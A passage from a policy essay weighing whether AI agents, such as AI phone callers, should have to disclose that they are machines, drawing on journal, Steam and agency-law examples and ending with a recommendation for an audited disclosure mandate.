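If AI saves 20%, the rule pays when AI videos are between 80% and 120% as good as handmade ones.

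The reason is that the creator keeps the whole saving from using AI, while the platform earns a share of revenue. A creator will publish an AI video that earns 10% less if it costs her 20% less to make, and the platform loses commission on the lost revenue. The rule makes AI less attractive, so some creators go back to working by hand. If AI is exactly as good as human work and costs 20% less, the rule cuts the share of creators using AI from a third to a fifth under the paper's illustrative values (a detector that is right 60% of the time and a 30% commission). The platform's income then rises by 1.4%, and creators together lose more than twice what the platform gains.

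Above the upper limit, the label mostly lowers viewers' opinion of videos they would otherwise have loved, and the platform does better without the rule. In Wu and colleagues' formulas, creators don't use AI at all below the lower limit, so the rule has no effect there, although they describe declarations as counterproductive when AI is poor.

When AI work is better than human work, the disclosure rule is worthwhile only if the cost saving from AI is neither too small nor too large. If AI videos are 20% better, the saving must be between about 20% and 65%. With a smaller saving, the creators who choose AI are mostly those whose audiences like the result, so the platform has little to correct. With a larger one, nearly everyone would use AI without the rule, and the label would hurt too many good videos.

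These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the optimal rule is the one most profitable for the platform, which leaves out the creators' savings. A government would count those savings, and creators as a group lose from the rule in every case the paper considers. The second is that viewers discount a labeled video but don't discount an unlabeled one, however many creators are hiding their use of AI. Skeptical viewers would discount every unlabeled video a little, including those made by humans, as the tire shop owner discounts every unidentified caller. A declaration rule would then protect honest human creators, a benefit the model leaves out. The model gives a reasonable explanation of why a store or video site might adopt such a rule and later drop it, but it is a poor guide to what the law should require for phone calls.

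### Declarations in scientific journals

Scientific journals often require authors to declare AI use, but hardly anyone checks, and few authors who use AI appear to declare it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on AI in writing, which nearly always required authors to declare its use. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 declared AI help. In early 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for each one that declared it. AI use grew as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

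The 0.1% figure is probably too low for journals in general, because most of the papers the researchers could get were open-access. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found a far higher share in a sample that included subscription articles. The declarations were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate statement. Asking directly seems to encourage disclosure even when nobody verifies the answer.

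Computer scientists often disclose AI use in their papers. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosure statements in 40% of papers accepted at one 2025 conference and 64% of submissions to another for 2026 (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*). Many of the statements covered using AI to polish prose or edit code, which the researchers they surveyed thought mattered less than using it to help design the research. Authors may be disclosing the uses they find least embarrassing.

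When a publisher checked, it found a good deal of undeclared AI use. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector over submissions to ten cancer journals. It flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024, but only 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT. If the detector wrongly flagged abstracts at that earlier rate in 2024, about 26 of that year's 2,749 flags would be false alarms. Yet fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, according to infoDOCKET (2025), although the publisher required it. Authors probably didn't expect anyone to compare the declaration with the text.

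In late 2023, the same journals banned reviewers from using AI. The number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 that quarter and then began rising again.

Some of this silence is deliberate. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they would be willing to. The likely motive is fear of stigma, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*. Confusion also plays a part. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* argues that inconsistent rules, and detectors that flag innocent authors, help explain a reported gap in orthopedics between 90% use and 1% disclosure. A disclosure rule for phone calls would be easier to follow, since a deployer almost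 certainly knows whether software is doing the talking.

### Declarations on Steam

Steam, Valve's online store for computer games, has had more success. Since January 2024, it has required developers to declare AI-generated content, and the declaration appears on the game's store page. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a count by a member of the gaming community, in which the share of new games with a declaration rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. These figures don't prove that compliance is high, because nobody knows how many developers still hide their use of AI.

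Developers have declared AI even though many believe it hurts them. Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*, reports that Tim Sweeney, who runs Valve's rival Epic Games, complained of a "Scarlet Letter of AI". Bazzaz and Cooper (2026), in *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, found that 68.4% of reviews of games that declared AI recommended the game, compared with 86.3% for games that generate content automatically with older, widely accepted methods. The gap doesn't measure the effect of the label, because the two groups of games differ in many other ways and some AI artwork is simply bad.

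Valve has two advantages over a journal. It approves each game before release, so it can ask every developer about AI use. Dent (2026) reports in *Valve just changed its Steam release rules* that AI-made titles have created a backlog in the approval process. Valve's customers also do much of the detecting. Bazzaz and Cooper describe players who count the fingers on characters' hands and check archived store pages to see whether a developer has changed its account.

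Voice platforms and phone companies could copy the first advantage by asking every business customer whether software will speak on its calls, and cutting off those that lie. They can't copy the second, because a shop owner who answers a call has no artwork to inspect. In January 2026, Valve also narrowed its rule to content that players encounter. A similarly narrow rule for calls would cover an agent that speaks but not software that picks the number to dial.

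### Won't fraudsters ignore it?

Fraudsters will ignore a mandate, as they ignore the laws against fraud. But many of the deployers with the most to gain from silence are ordinary businesses that regulators can find and fine. One is the lender whose chatbot made four-fifths fewer sales when it disclosed that it was a machine.

When honest deployers comply, fraud also becomes easier to find. Suppose shops in a town get 1,000 calls: 600 from people, 380 from honest deployers' AI agents and 20 from fraudsters' AI agents. If none of the agents identifies itself, a phone company with software that detects synthetic voices can't easily pick out the fraud, because only 5% of the machine calls are fraudulent. Now suppose that under a mandate, honest deployers' agents announce themselves on 95% of their calls. That leaves 39 unannounced machine calls, of which 20, or 51%, come from fraudsters, so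 the phone company has good reason to investigate all 39.

The shop owner, who has no such software, is in a worse position. Before the mandate, 2% of unannounced callers were fraudsters. Afterwards, 20 out of 639 are, or 3.1%, because the machines that comply now announce themselves. The number of fraudulent calls hasn't changed, but he may now relax when he hears no announcement. A government that introduces a mandate should tell people that a caller who doesn't mention AI may still be a machine.

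### Making the silent side liable

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, encourages disclosure without inspectors. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) sets out the US rule. If a human agent makes a contract without revealing that he is acting for someone else, both he and the person he was acting for, the undisclosed principal, are bound by it. If he says whom he represents, he normally isn't bound, which gives him a reason to disclose.

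As it stands, the rule doesn't fit software. The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, and a program has no money to pay with. The traditional rule also deals with a buyer who stays hidden behind a known agent, but in the tire call the owner knew the buyer's name and didn't know that a machine was speaking for her.

A legislature could adapt it by making the company that runs an unannounced AI agent liable for the deals the agent makes. If the driver refused to pay the $560, the tire shop could collect from the calling service. A similar rule could hold a landlord to any promise its AI agent makes to a tenant in an unlabeled email.

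This approach needs much less detection than a fine, because a dispute tends to reveal how the two sides made the deal. But it only helps when there is a dispute, so it would do nothing for a shop owner who gives away $80 in a sale that everyone honors, or for a bartender who only quotes a price.

### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that would tell whoever deals with an agent that AI is involved. An identifier could also link to information such as who is responsible for the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) applies the idea to single instances, such as one chat session, so that an investigator could find out which instance caused a problem and whom to contact to stop it. According to the paper, IDs are needed most where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people.

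A compulsory identifier would work with websites and other agents, which can't listen to a spoken disclosure. On a phone call, it could appear on the screen with the caller's number before the recipient answers. The recipient would also learn who runs the agent, which the statement "this is an automated system" doesn't reveal.

Compulsory identifiers share the main weakness of signed web requests, which is that an agent without an identifier looks like a person. The law would therefore have to put the duty on companies that know they are handling an agent, such as the voice platform that generates its speech. Identifiers also create privacy and competition risks. If an agent uses the same identifier at different shops, the shops can combine their records to work out what its user has been buying. A company that issues identifiers could also shut out a competitor's agents by refusing to issue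 them identifiers.

### Proving that a person is there

Credentials for people avoid the problem of machines that don't identify themselves, because a machine has no credential to show. In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe how this could work online. A trusted body, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. Her device can then prove to a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. She has a different pseudonym on each site, so two sites can't match their records and the issuer can't track her across sites.

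If callers could do the same, the shop owner could treat anyone without a credential as a machine.

The privacy protection depends on good design and honest operation. The applicant still has to prove to the issuer once that she is a person, perhaps with a passport or an eye scan, and people who lack documents or distrust the authorities may go without a credential. If enough services demanded one, people without it would be shut out of much of online life, and a government that issued credentials could silence someone by revoking hers. A mandate to disclose machine involvement puts the burden on the companies that chose to use machines rather than on everybody else.

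A credential also proves only that a person holds it. The driver could lend hers to the calling service, and the owner would then be talking to software that uses a human's credential. Limiting each person to one credential still stops a fraudster from posing as 3,000 people at once, so the scheme is more useful against mass deception than against a single haggling agent.

### For and against a general mandate

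The best argument for requiring every AI agent to identify itself to the people it deals with is that those people can't protect themselves. They don't think to ask, they rarely find out afterwards, and each loses too little to complain. The deployer only has to add one sentence to disclose. A rule without exceptions also avoids the confusion that patchy rules on restaurant grade cards probably caused in Los Angeles.

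Some would add that people are entitled to know that they are dealing with a machine, whatever the effect on sales. Nature Middle East (2019) quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who hoped that "we default to a right to know in most situations", or at least in those where an interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

However, a general mandate does the most harm where the machine is good at its job and people reject it out of prejudice, and it does little to protect people from persuasion. It is also weakest against the deployers who do the most damage. If they go undetected, honest companies lose business to them, and the public comes to trust the wrong callers more. Wales can make restaurants display poor hygiene ratings because inspectors know where to find them, but many callers have no known address.

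The four questions give different answers for different uses.

| Use | Does the deployer lose by disclosing? | Do people miss the inference? | Are others harmed? | Can anyone detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI books a restaurant table | Hardly | Often | A little | Yes, if the service keeps records |
| An established company's AI sells or bargains by phone | Often | Often | Yes | Yes, if the company keeps records |
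| A fraudster's AI calls from a disposable number | Yes | Often | Yes | Rarely |
| AI shops on a large website | Often, if the site blocks agents | Less often | Somewhat | Often |

The case for a mandate is strongest for sales and bargaining calls by companies that a regulator can find. Booking calls don't need one, but including them would add almost no burden and would avoid disputes about which calls count as bargaining. A sensible law would therefore cover any AI voice that phones a stranger, and put the duty on the company that operates it. Large websites can set and enforce their own rules, and pressure on phone companies is likely to do more against fraudsters than another fine would.

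Keeping records matters more than the size of the penalty. If the calling service had to keep its recordings and let an auditor listen to a random 100 of them, a service that skipped the announcement on one call in 20 would have a 99% chance of getting caught. Without audits, enforcement would depend on complaints, and people who think they spoke to a human have no reason to complain about a missing announcement.
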